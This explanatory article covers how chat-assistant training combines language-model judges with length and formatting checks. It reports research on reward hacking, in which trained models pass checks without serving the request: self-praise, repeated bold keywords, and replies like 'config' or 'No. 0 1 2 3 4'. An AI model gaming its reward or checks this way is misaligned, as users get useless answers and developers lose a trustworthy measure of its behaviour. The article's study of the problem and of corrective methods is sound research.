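# Combining language-model judges with length and formatting rules as rewards for chat assistants

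## What is being rewarded, and how does the reward change the model?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to continue ordinary text, then to imitate good answers to requests. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. For open-ended conversation, the reward usually has several sources. A second language model, called the judge, rates quality and style, short programs check the formatting, and other terms discourage long answers.

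Developers combine language-model judges with length and formatting rules because each can catch failures that the other misses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to "explain this in under 150 words, without bullet points." A program can count the words and look for lines that start with a bullet. Both checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but an empty response would pass both. A judge can assess whether the explanation is correct and whether its tone suits the user, but if it is instructed to rate only quality, it may well give its top score to a 400-word answer with five headings.

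In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sort the sources of reward into three groups. A reward model is a network trained on many comparisons between pairs of answers to output a score directly. A rule-based reward comes from a program, such as a format check or a test of whether a sum is correct. A judge is a language model prompted to score answers, often against written criteria. Developers supplement the main reward with smaller "shaping" terms for length, format or style, and most add all the terms together with fixed weights. Yang and colleagues warn that each added term is one more thing the model being trained can exploit.

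Companies rarely publish the rewards they use in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a flattering version of GPT-4o that the company withdrew within days, lists some of the company's rewards. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification of model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI adds that the choice of rewards and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

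### One round of training

Two algorithms dominate this stage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network alongside the policy to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, saves a lot of memory by omitting that network. Instead, it has the policy answer the same prompt many times and compares each answer's score with the average.

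A round of GRPO starts with a prompt from a dataset. The policy writes a group of answers to it, which differ because the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. Each answer then receives one reward for the whole text, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

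Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Finally, the algorithm updates the model's parameters so that the tokens of an answer with a positive advantage become more probable in that context, and the tokens of an answer with a negative advantage become less probable. The process then repeats with the next batch of prompts.

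Suppose the policy writes four answers to the 150-word request. The judge gives between 0 and 1, and each of the two program checks adds 0.5 if the answer passes. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Judge | Length check | Bullet check | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 words, prose | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | +1.15 |
| 140 words, bullets | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 | +0.23 |
| 260 words, prose | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | +0.23 |
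| 300 words, bullets | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.61 |

The average is 1.3 and the standard deviation about 0.44. The answer that kept to both limits gains the most, as it should. But the 140-word answer with bullets also gets a positive advantage, although it broke an explicit instruction, because answers are compared only within the group and the worst one pulled the average down. Since all tokens of an answer share one advantage, the update makes the bullets slightly more likely along with the good explanation around them. The two middle answers broke different rules but get the same advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss of information to adding the rewards together before computing the advantage.

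The formula cancels out any part of the score that all answers in a group share. If a generous judge adds 0.2 to every answer's score, no advantage changes, and if every answer gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Small gaps between rewards, on the other hand, grow when they are divided by the standard deviation. In a group of two, rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a trade-off. Dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers barely differ. The Dr. GRPO variant leaves the division out, but the model then learns less from hard questions that only one or two answers in the group got right. That is a real drawback for mathematics. The case for dividing is weaker with a judge, since a gap of 0.01 may only reflect the judge's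 inconsistency.

### What holds the model back

Left alone, this procedure can change a model quickly and badly. GRPO has two restraints, both visible in its objective, the quantity that training tries to maximise:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

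The symbol $\rho_i$ is the probability that the current model $\pi_\theta$ assigns to the text, divided by the probability assigned by the version of the model that wrote it. Training code computes this ratio for each token. The ratio starts at 1 and changes when the algorithm takes several steps on the same batch of answers; Lambert gives one to four steps as common practice. Clipping limits how far the batch can push the ratio. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token from a good answer started with a probability of 10%, the batch can raise it to 12% and then has no further effect on it. If the token came from a bad answer, the batch can lower its probability to 8%. Clipping only limits movement in the intended direction, so if an earlier step lowered the probability of a token from a good answer, the algorithm can still raise it again.

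Clipping restrains a single round. It does nothing about a thousand rounds that all lean the same way, and that is the job of the second term, the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

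The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model before reinforcement learning. The expression averages over answers $y$ that the current model writes to a prompt $x$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the current model often writes answers that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

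How the reward and the penalty balance is easiest to see from the solution of the plain KL-penalised problem, which Lambert derives. The ideal policy is the starting model, reweighted:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The reward multiplies the odds of each answer that the starting model could already have written. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about seven. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so its end point differs in detail, but a small, consistent difference in reward still produces a large difference in behaviour.

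According to Lambert, most training on human preferences still includes the penalty in 2026, but many teams that train reasoning models on checkable answers have removed it. Removing it is easier to justify when the reward is for a correct final number than when it is a judge's opinion.

### How judges came to supply the reward

Learning a reward from opinions is older than chat assistants. The main reference in Lambert's history is a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who trained programs to play Atari games using people's choices between pairs of short clips. A second network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and used it for summarising text soon after.

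OpenAI's InstructGPT then established the three-step recipe that became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI trained the model to imitate roughly 10,000 example answers, trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to increase the scores the model's answers received from the reward model. ChatGPT was trained with the same methods, with slight changes to the data collection.

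Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced part of the human labelling by having a language model choose the better of two answers according to a written principle. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. The drawback is that a model tends to make the same mistake each time, whereas people's mistakes vary. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while model data has low noise and high bias.

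The training of Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, added a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. DeepSeek-R1's training used the approach at a larger scale in 2025. It suits mathematics and code, but most requests to an assistant have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers began in late 2024 to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one at a time.

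Lambert reproduces a rubric for grading answers to a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Its hard rules require, among other things, exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Its looser principles include clear organisation and language that stimulates curiosity. The reward is the sum of the judge's verdicts, weighted by importance. Splitting one vague question into ten narrower ones helps, but a model still answers all ten, including those about style.

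### When the reward rises and the quality does not

None of these rewards is the thing the developers want. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

The first term is the true quality of the answer. The second is bias, which is what the judge consistently adds for features unrelated to the task, such as length or a flattering tone. The third is random error. They define reward hacking as training that raises the average of $B$ while the average of $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ stays flat or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) repeats a stricter definition from 2022, under which true quality must fall. The looser definition seems more useful for chat assistants, because answers can gain padding for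 a long time during training without becoming less correct.

Random error does limited damage because it favours different answers at different times, and most of it averages out over thousands of groups. Bias pushes in the same direction every time, so its effects accumulate. The algorithm cannot separate bias from quality because it receives only their sum, $r_{\mathrm{true}} + B$. In the formula for the ideal policy, the exponential splits into $\exp(r_{\mathrm{true}}/\beta)$ times $\exp(B/\beta)$, so a tenth of a point of bias raises an answer's odds exactly as much as a tenth of a point of quality. A larger KL penalty weakens both effects in the same proportion.

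Which of the two the policy mostly learns depends on what varies within the groups. Early in training the answers differ a lot in substance. Some are wrong or leave out half the question, and the answers the judge scores highest are mostly the better ones. Later the policy can do little more to improve the substance, but it can always add a heading or another reassuring sentence. The remaining spread in the scores then comes largely from $B$, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that spread up to unit size. Quality starts to fall when the rewarded feature interferes with the content, as when a sentence praising the answer takes up words that a 150-word explanation needed.

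Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a further reason in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable and depend most on surface features. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

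This is hard to demonstrate in ordinary training because true quality can't be observed directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added a bias of known size to the reward. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, a second checked for a single chosen feature, and answers with that feature received a bonus of 0.5. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on instruction-following tasks and health questions. In separate runs, the bonus was given for particular words, a particular output structure, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

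The worst result came from rewarding self-praise on the health questions. That model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, compared with 47.4 after the same training without the bonus and 42.8 before any reinforcement learning. In the two runs without hacking, the researchers suspect that the model almost never produced the feature by chance. That would fit how advantages are calculated, because a bonus that no answer in the group receives does not change any answer's advantage. The planted bonus was large, and the "clean" score also came from a language model with its own biases, so the experiment is good evidence for the mechanism but little evidence of how often it operates in normal training.

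Earlier work found a similar pattern without planting anything. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Studies with judges now use the same method. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-scores the answers with a panel of three stronger models that are kept out of training.

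The separate check is necessary because reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. As Lambert points out, a policy that over-optimises its reward really has become better at earning it, and that skill can carry over to new prompts. Testing on new prompts with the same judge will therefore not expose the problem.

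## How can a program score formatting and stated limits?

Many requests to a chat assistant include conditions on the form of the answer, which a few lines of code can check. A program can try to parse the text as JSON, a common format for structured data. It can also look for a required pair of tags, or count paragraphs, list items, bold phrases, emojis and words.

It is safer to check length limits with a program than with a language-model judge. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash classify 100 chatbot answers by length. It identified 70% of the answers labelled as brief but only 14% of those labelled as verbose. The labels came from another language model, and the test concerned an impression of wordiness rather than an exact count. Still, a judge that misses this many verbose answers is a poor choice for enforcing a 150-word limit.

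### Writing a check

Take again the user who wants an explanation in under 150 words and without bullet points. A simple check could be:

```
function form_score(answer):
    text  = answer without markdown symbols
    words = pieces of text separated by spaces or line breaks
    short = 1 if 0 < count(words) < 150, otherwise 0
    items = lines of answer that begin with "- ", "* " or "• "
    plain = 1 if count(items) = 0, otherwise 0
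    return (short + plain) / 2
```

Nearly every line of the program involves a decision. Splitting at spaces makes "well-known" one word and "well known" two, so a policy trained to stay within a word limit could learn to hyphenate. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a long answer in either might count as a handful of words. The list rule misses numbered items and would mistake a line of dialogue that opens with a dash for a list item.

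A program can check these rules strictly or loosely. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the benchmark IFEval, reports both scores. The loose version also accepts an answer if it passes after some cleaning, such as removing the first or last line or the marks for bold text. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON after the words "Sure, here is the answer:", which passes the loose test and fails the strict one. In training, a strict reward pushes the policy to drop this preamble, while a loose one doesn't penalize it. Strict scoring makes sense if other software will read the output, but it may penalize harmless variation if a person will read it in a chat window.

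The function above also treats 151 words and 400 words as the same failure. A graded version could subtract credit in proportion to the excess, so that 165 words earn 0.9 of the length score and 300 words earn nothing. This helps early in training, when all the answers to a prompt may exceed the limit and an all-or-nothing check would teach the policy nothing. The drawback is that a near miss now pays, although an answer one character too long for a web form is useless to the person filling it in. (Penalties on length that no user asked for raise different problems, which come later.)

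### Several limits in one prompt

People often state more than one condition, and the program has to turn several verdicts into one number. Three rules are in use:

| Conditions met, out of three | Average | All or nothing | Average with a bonus for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use the average. In an experiment by Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, an answer earned 1 for meeting every condition and 1/256 otherwise, which is close to all or nothing. The last column follows a formula from Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*:

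$$r = \frac{c + w\,a}{1 + w}, \qquad w = 0.5$$

Here $c$ is the share of conditions met, and $a$ is 1 only if the answer meets all of them. With three conditions, meeting the third adds two and a half times as much to the reward as meeting the second. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a user who set three limits usually wants all three, but the policy still gets some credit for meeting only one or two.

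All-or-nothing scoring is workable when the model already succeeds occasionally, because training can reinforce those successes. *VerIF* (2025) checked for such successes on IFEval in two models that had not yet had reinforcement learning. The share of prompts they answered correctly at least once was over 20% higher with 64 attempts per prompt than with one.

### From benchmark to training reward

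IFEval has 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of checkable instruction. In one prompt, from the documentation of Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the model must summarize a Wikipedia article in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. A short Python function checks each condition, so developers soon used the same functions to supply rewards.

By 2025, scores above 80% were common, even for small models. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned those 25 instructions rather than the general skill. They wrote a second benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new kinds of constraint, such as a word count within a given range or an emoji at the end of every sentence. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on it.

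The same researchers then trained on such checks, using GRPO on roughly 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. They attached up to six constraints to ordinary requests and kept a list of constraint pairs that contradict each other. The constraints came from IFEval and from IFTrain, a new set of 29 that does not overlap with IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, so part of the skill carried over to unfamiliar constraints.

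The range of limits in the training prompts affected how well models followed stated limits. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on that range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. An assistant meant to respect "in 50 words" should therefore be trained on prompts that include limits that small.

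Scores have since risen. Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, met 72.3% of IFBench's constraints before Mehta and Chen trained it further. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models from 2025 and 2026 on documents with up to 80 conditions. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each condition applied to one named section, but 0.71 when the conditions applied to the whole response, as they do in IFEval. The best model on whole-response conditions, Kimi K3, averaged 0.84. Nearly all models still scored lower on these conditions when the number of conditions was similar, so rules that span a whole answer seem to be hard in themselves.

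### Format and length as rewards in mathematics

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested how much models can learn from form alone by training them on mathematics problems without telling them whether their answers were right. One reward was 1 if a program could read the final answer as a well-formed mathematical expression and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward for correct answers.

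For about the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost identically whether it was rewarded for format alone or for correctness. Those steps brought over 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run barely improved afterwards, even after 100 steps, because a model that already writes readable answers has nothing more to gain from the reward. Its average over three tests rose from 36.6 to 51.6, compared with 53.0 for the run that rewarded correctness.

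The researchers then added a term for length. With $x$ as the answer's length divided by the maximum allowed, and $p = 0.5$, it is:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & x \le p \\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & x > p \end{cases}$$

An answer half the maximum length earns 1, one a quarter of the maximum earns 0.75, and one at the maximum earns −1. An answer in the wrong format earns at most 0, whatever its length. Training with this reward averaged 56.8, which is higher than training on correct answers. But more than half of that advantage comes from one test, AIME 2024, where the difference is two problems out of thirty, so it is fairer to call the two methods about equally good.

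A reward that checks format but ignores correctness can still make a model more accurate. Xin and colleagues argue that this happens because the base model could already solve the problems but presented its work badly. On one test set, the base model solved 50.8% of the problems in a single attempt and 94.0% when given 64 attempts, the same 64-attempt score as after format-only training. The result also depends on the model. Rewarding format alone produced about 91% of the gain from rewarding correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 59% for a Llama model and 44% for a Mistral model.

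Little of this transfers to chat. In mathematics, a correct answer in the wrong format scores zero, so learning the format raises the score on problems the model could already solve. A request for advice on a difficult conversation with a landlord has no such correct answer to recover, and a perfectly formatted reply can still be bad advice. The speed of learning probably does carry over. Policies learn formatting rules within a few dozen steps, and once every answer in a group passes, the check no longer contributes to the advantages. The model then learns only from the other terms in the reward, and if there are none, nothing in the reward keeps it answering the question.

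### Passing the check without answering the request

Pyatkin and colleagues noticed this failure in their own models. One prompt was a question about what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, with the requirement that the answer have at least 972 words, highlight six sections and include five keywords. The trained model printed the keywords in bold, over and over. The training that raised the Tülu model's IFEval score to 92.2 also lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a judge-based test of general helpfulness, from 33.5 to 21.3.

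The reverse happens when the constraint is a prohibition, because a short answer has fewer chances to break it. When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the median length of its answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps, by which time the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 after 390. At step 180, 28.5% of the answers had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8, and at step 390, 38% did. These answers included bare keywords and empty section headings, though some of the prompts may have deserved a short reply.

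The most thorough study of the problem, by Yoon and colleagues (October 2026), separates two measurements that a benchmark like IFBench combines. *Constraint satisfaction* is the share of prompts on which the program accepts the answer. *Response quality* is a rating from 1 to 10 by a language model that sees the request without the added constraints. For current frontier models, the researchers averaged the ratings of three strong judges.

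Those frontier models all answered well when they got the request alone. Quality fell when the constraints were added, and the models that satisfied the most constraints tended to lose the most quality. When a request required the answer to include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. The judges gave that answer 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the requirement.

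Some loss of quality is unavoidable under constraints such as explaining relativity in words that begin with successive letters of the alphabet. Comparing models also can't show the effect of training, so the researchers trained five small model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. The reward was the average of the pass-or-fail checks. Mean constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while mean quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five configurations, and it fell most on rules about individual words.

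The failures are easy to recognise. When asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, a trained model answered "config". When asked to define four musical forms in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, it listed the four names without defining them. The study does not count how many answers were hacks of this kind, but it does measure the average change in quality. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where a model had failed the check before training and passed it afterwards. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed both times and so had no need to change its answer.

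When combining the checks, Yoon and colleagues gave partial credit and Goldstein and colleagues gave almost none, but answers got shorter in both cases. Partial credit therefore does not prevent this when the reward does not depend on the request.

### Putting the request back into the reward

Yoon and colleagues derive their correction from Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the answer. The most probable answer given both $x$ and $c$ is the one that maximises

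$$\log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term concerns whether the answer meets the constraints, which the program checks. The second is how plausible the answer is as a reply to the request alone, and the usual reward leaves it out. Estimating the second term takes little compute, because training with a KL penalty already keeps a frozen copy of the starting model. Given the request without the constraints, this copy computes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, written $\ell$. In one example, the user wants "relativistic speed" explained with an emoji after every sentence. The starting model's answer has $\ell = -1.25$, a typical token probability of about 29%. The answer from the model trained on checks alone has $\ell = -5.05$, or about 0.6%.

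Simply adding this term to the reward fails, because the most predictable text is repetitive text. The researchers' method, CALIF, therefore pays for staying inside a range. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The log-probabilities of those two answers, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, become the lower and upper bounds. If $v$ is the score from the checks, the reward is:

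$$r = \begin{cases} v & \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

An answer inside the range that fails every check also gets 0. When every answer in a group passes the checks and none exceeds the upper bound, their rewards differ only by the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation scales up that difference, even if the bonus is only 0.1 and a check is worth up to 1. That may be why bonuses from 0.001 to 1.0 all preserved quality in the experiments.

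The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, show what each part does:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks plus plain likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and quality slightly, to 4.59. The gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half of what the checks alone had produced, though a good part of that larger gain came from answers like "config". On three other benchmarks, where judges apply detailed rubrics, the CALIF models beat their starting points in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on checks alone did so in 14. Strengthening the KL penalty was not an adequate substitute for CALIF, because the strength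 that restored the smallest model's quality to 3.98 raised constraint satisfaction only to 23.00.

A bonus from a language-model judge is the obvious alternative to CALIF. In Yoon and colleagues' comparison, a 30-billion-parameter judge produced better-rated answers than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23 for the Tülu model) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89 against 29.78). That judge used the same instructions as the final quality rating, which favours it. Pyatkin and colleagues had tried something similar in 2025. When an answer met the constraints, they added 1 to its reward if a reward model also rated it highly and subtracted 0.5 if the reward model did not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30. CALIF, from the same starting model, also ended near 30 on IFBench, whereas checks alone had reached 44.6. The set-ups differ, but these results suggest that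 much of the higher score came from neglecting the request.

Goldstein and colleagues include content requirements in the criteria. Their training tasks ask for a document and list what each section must discuss. A judge checks those points and a program checks the rest. With this training, the same Qwen2.5-7B kept writing answers with a median of 389 words or more, and none of the sampled answers was both high-scoring and under 30 words. But the model became more specialised, and its IFBench score rose only from 0.270 to 0.278, whereas training on IFTrain had raised it to 0.430.

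### A judge's reward, a program's test

A model can also get better at following rules that programs check even when the reward doesn't use a program. Mehta and Chen of the data company Surge AI trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on the company's own collection of requests with many constraints, and published the results in November 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol judged each answer against a rubric written by experts, and the reward followed the formula with the completeness bonus. Only the evaluation on IFBench used programs. There, the share of constraints met rose from 72.3% to 76.8%, a gain of 4.5 points (95% interval 2.4 to 6.7).

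The model improved more on the other benchmarks. Its score rose from 50.6% to 58.3% on AdvancedIF, which uses expert rubrics and a different judge, and from 58.3% to 66.6% on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model retains instructions from earlier in a conversation. These gains make it unlikely that the model had started to satisfy constraints at the expense of the user's request, although nobody rated the quality of its IFBench answers directly.

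The model also became more cautious about formatting, and the share of IFBench answers with unrequested bold text fell from 17.1% to 5.8%. This caution lowered its score on one IFBench rule, which requires each line to be indented further than the last. The trained model more often put such lines in a code block, which preserves the spacing on screen. The program rejected these answers because the markers that open and close a code block are not indented, and success on the rule fell from 56.9% to 33.3%. A person looking at the answers on screen would probably have seen the indentation they asked for.

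## How does a language-model judge turn an answer into a score?

Unlike a word-counting program, a language-model judge returns text, which the training code has to turn into a numerical reward. The code fills a template with the user's request, the policy's answer and some instructions, runs the judge on it, and extracts the score from the output. The main designs differ in what they ask the judge to do, and so in how much they leave it to decide.

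### Ratings, comparisons and reference answers

In the simplest template, the judge gives one overall score, usually from 1 to 10, which the code rescales to between 0 and 1. This takes one call per answer and no preparation. But the template doesn't specify how much correctness, tone and length should count, so the judge may weigh them differently from one answer to the next.

A judge can also compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. To give each of the $G$ answers in a group its own reward, the code can match every answer with every other and average the results:

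$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} m_{ij}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $i$ beats answer $j$, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A group of eight needs 28 matches, or 56 if the judge receives each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer that comes first. Comparison can separate two answers that would each get an 8 on their own. However, a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. The rewards in a group also always average 0.5, whether the answers are good or bad. This doesn't harm training, because GRPO subtracts the average anyway, but developers can't tell from the reward whether the policy is improving. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that a comparison combines all the criteria into one verdict, which hides what was wrong with the losing answer.

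A judge can compare an answer with a reference written by an expert or a stronger model, which works best for factual questions. In the training described in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), an answer scores 1 if the judge finds that it agrees with the reference and 0 otherwise. But weaker judges may accept wrong answers that are very long, and the policy can then learn to write them. For a request such as a birthday speech, the reference is only one of many good answers, and the judge's template has to make this clear.

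### A rubric, criterion by criterion

With a rubric, the judge answers a series of yes-or-no questions and the code adds up the results. A common formula is:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, z_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(w_k,0)}$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that answer $y$ fits criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The denominator includes only the positive weights, so an answer with every merit and no faults scores 1. Without the division, a prompt with twenty criteria would give higher scores than a prompt with five.

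Here is a small style rubric for a beginner's question, with two invented answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question in the first two sentences | +3 | yes | yes |
| Explains each technical term on first use | +2 | yes | yes |
| Has a tone that suits a beginner | +1 | no | yes |
| Praises the user or the question | −1 | no | yes |
| Repeats a point it has already made | −2 | yes | no |
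| Reward | | 3/6 = 0.50 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The lowest possible reward is −3/6, or −0.5. Some developers instead keep all weights positive by rewriting each fault as a merit, such as "avoids repeating a point", worth +2. Answer A then scores 6/9, or 0.67, and answer B scores 8/9, or 0.89. An empty answer, which has no merits and no faults, rises from 0 to 0.33.

The choice makes no difference when this is the only reward GRPO uses. The new reward is always $(6r+3)/9$, and GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels both the shift and the change of scale. The choice matters once developers add a length or format reward. The gap between A and B has shrunk from 0.33 to 0.22 while the other reward has stayed the same size, so style now counts for less.

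### Finer scores from the same judge

A yes-or-no verdict throws away most of what the judge has computed. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token it could write there. The code can read these probabilities and take the expected score:

$$\bar{s}=\sum_{s=1}^{10} s\; p(s\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7, a 30% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 6. For another answer, it gives 60% to 7, 10% to 8 and 30% to 6. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.2 and 6.8. For a yes-or-no criterion, the equivalent is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses an expected score of this kind in one of its safety tests.

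Reading probabilities can also make a judge more accurate. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3 models check science answers against rubrics and measured their agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.609 when it wrote out its verdicts and 0.756 when the researchers read the probabilities. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved only from 0.443 to 0.449.

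If the probabilities are unavailable, the code can run the judge several times and average the votes. Averaging five yes-or-no votes gives six possible scores instead of two. Voting is also useful when the judge writes an explanation before its score, because the probabilities depend on that explanation and a different one might have led to a different score. The computation required is proportional to the number of votes. Neither method removes bias, since a judge that favours long answers will favour them in every vote.

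### Why developers run their own judges

Many recent experiments use an open-weight model as the judge. Researchers who run the model themselves have full access to its probabilities, and their training doesn't stop when an outside service is overloaded. They can also keep using the same version. Xie and colleagues point out that an experiment with a company's model is hard to repeat exactly, because the company may not keep that version available.

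Some methods need even more access to the judge, which rules out judges that return only text. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. After each favourable verdict, it uses the gradient of the verdict's probability to calculate how strongly each token of the answer contributed, and divides the reward among the tokens accordingly. Plain GRPO gives all tokens of an answer the same advantage. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 68.9 on a test of research questions after training with Grad2Reward, compared with 65.9 after ordinary GRPO.

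Cost matters less than it may seem, at least for small experiments. With eight answers per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, each prompt needs 60 verdicts, so one pass over 17,000 prompts takes about a million. Xie and colleagues paid roughly $2.43 for 3,766 verdicts from GPT-4o, and at that rate a million would cost about $650. But long conversations and repeated runs raise the cost quickly.

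A judge run on one's own hardware still takes computing time. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts used 25 hours in total across its calls. Many calls ran in parallel, so the whole training run took only 11 hours and 12 minutes.

### The judge in Olmo 3

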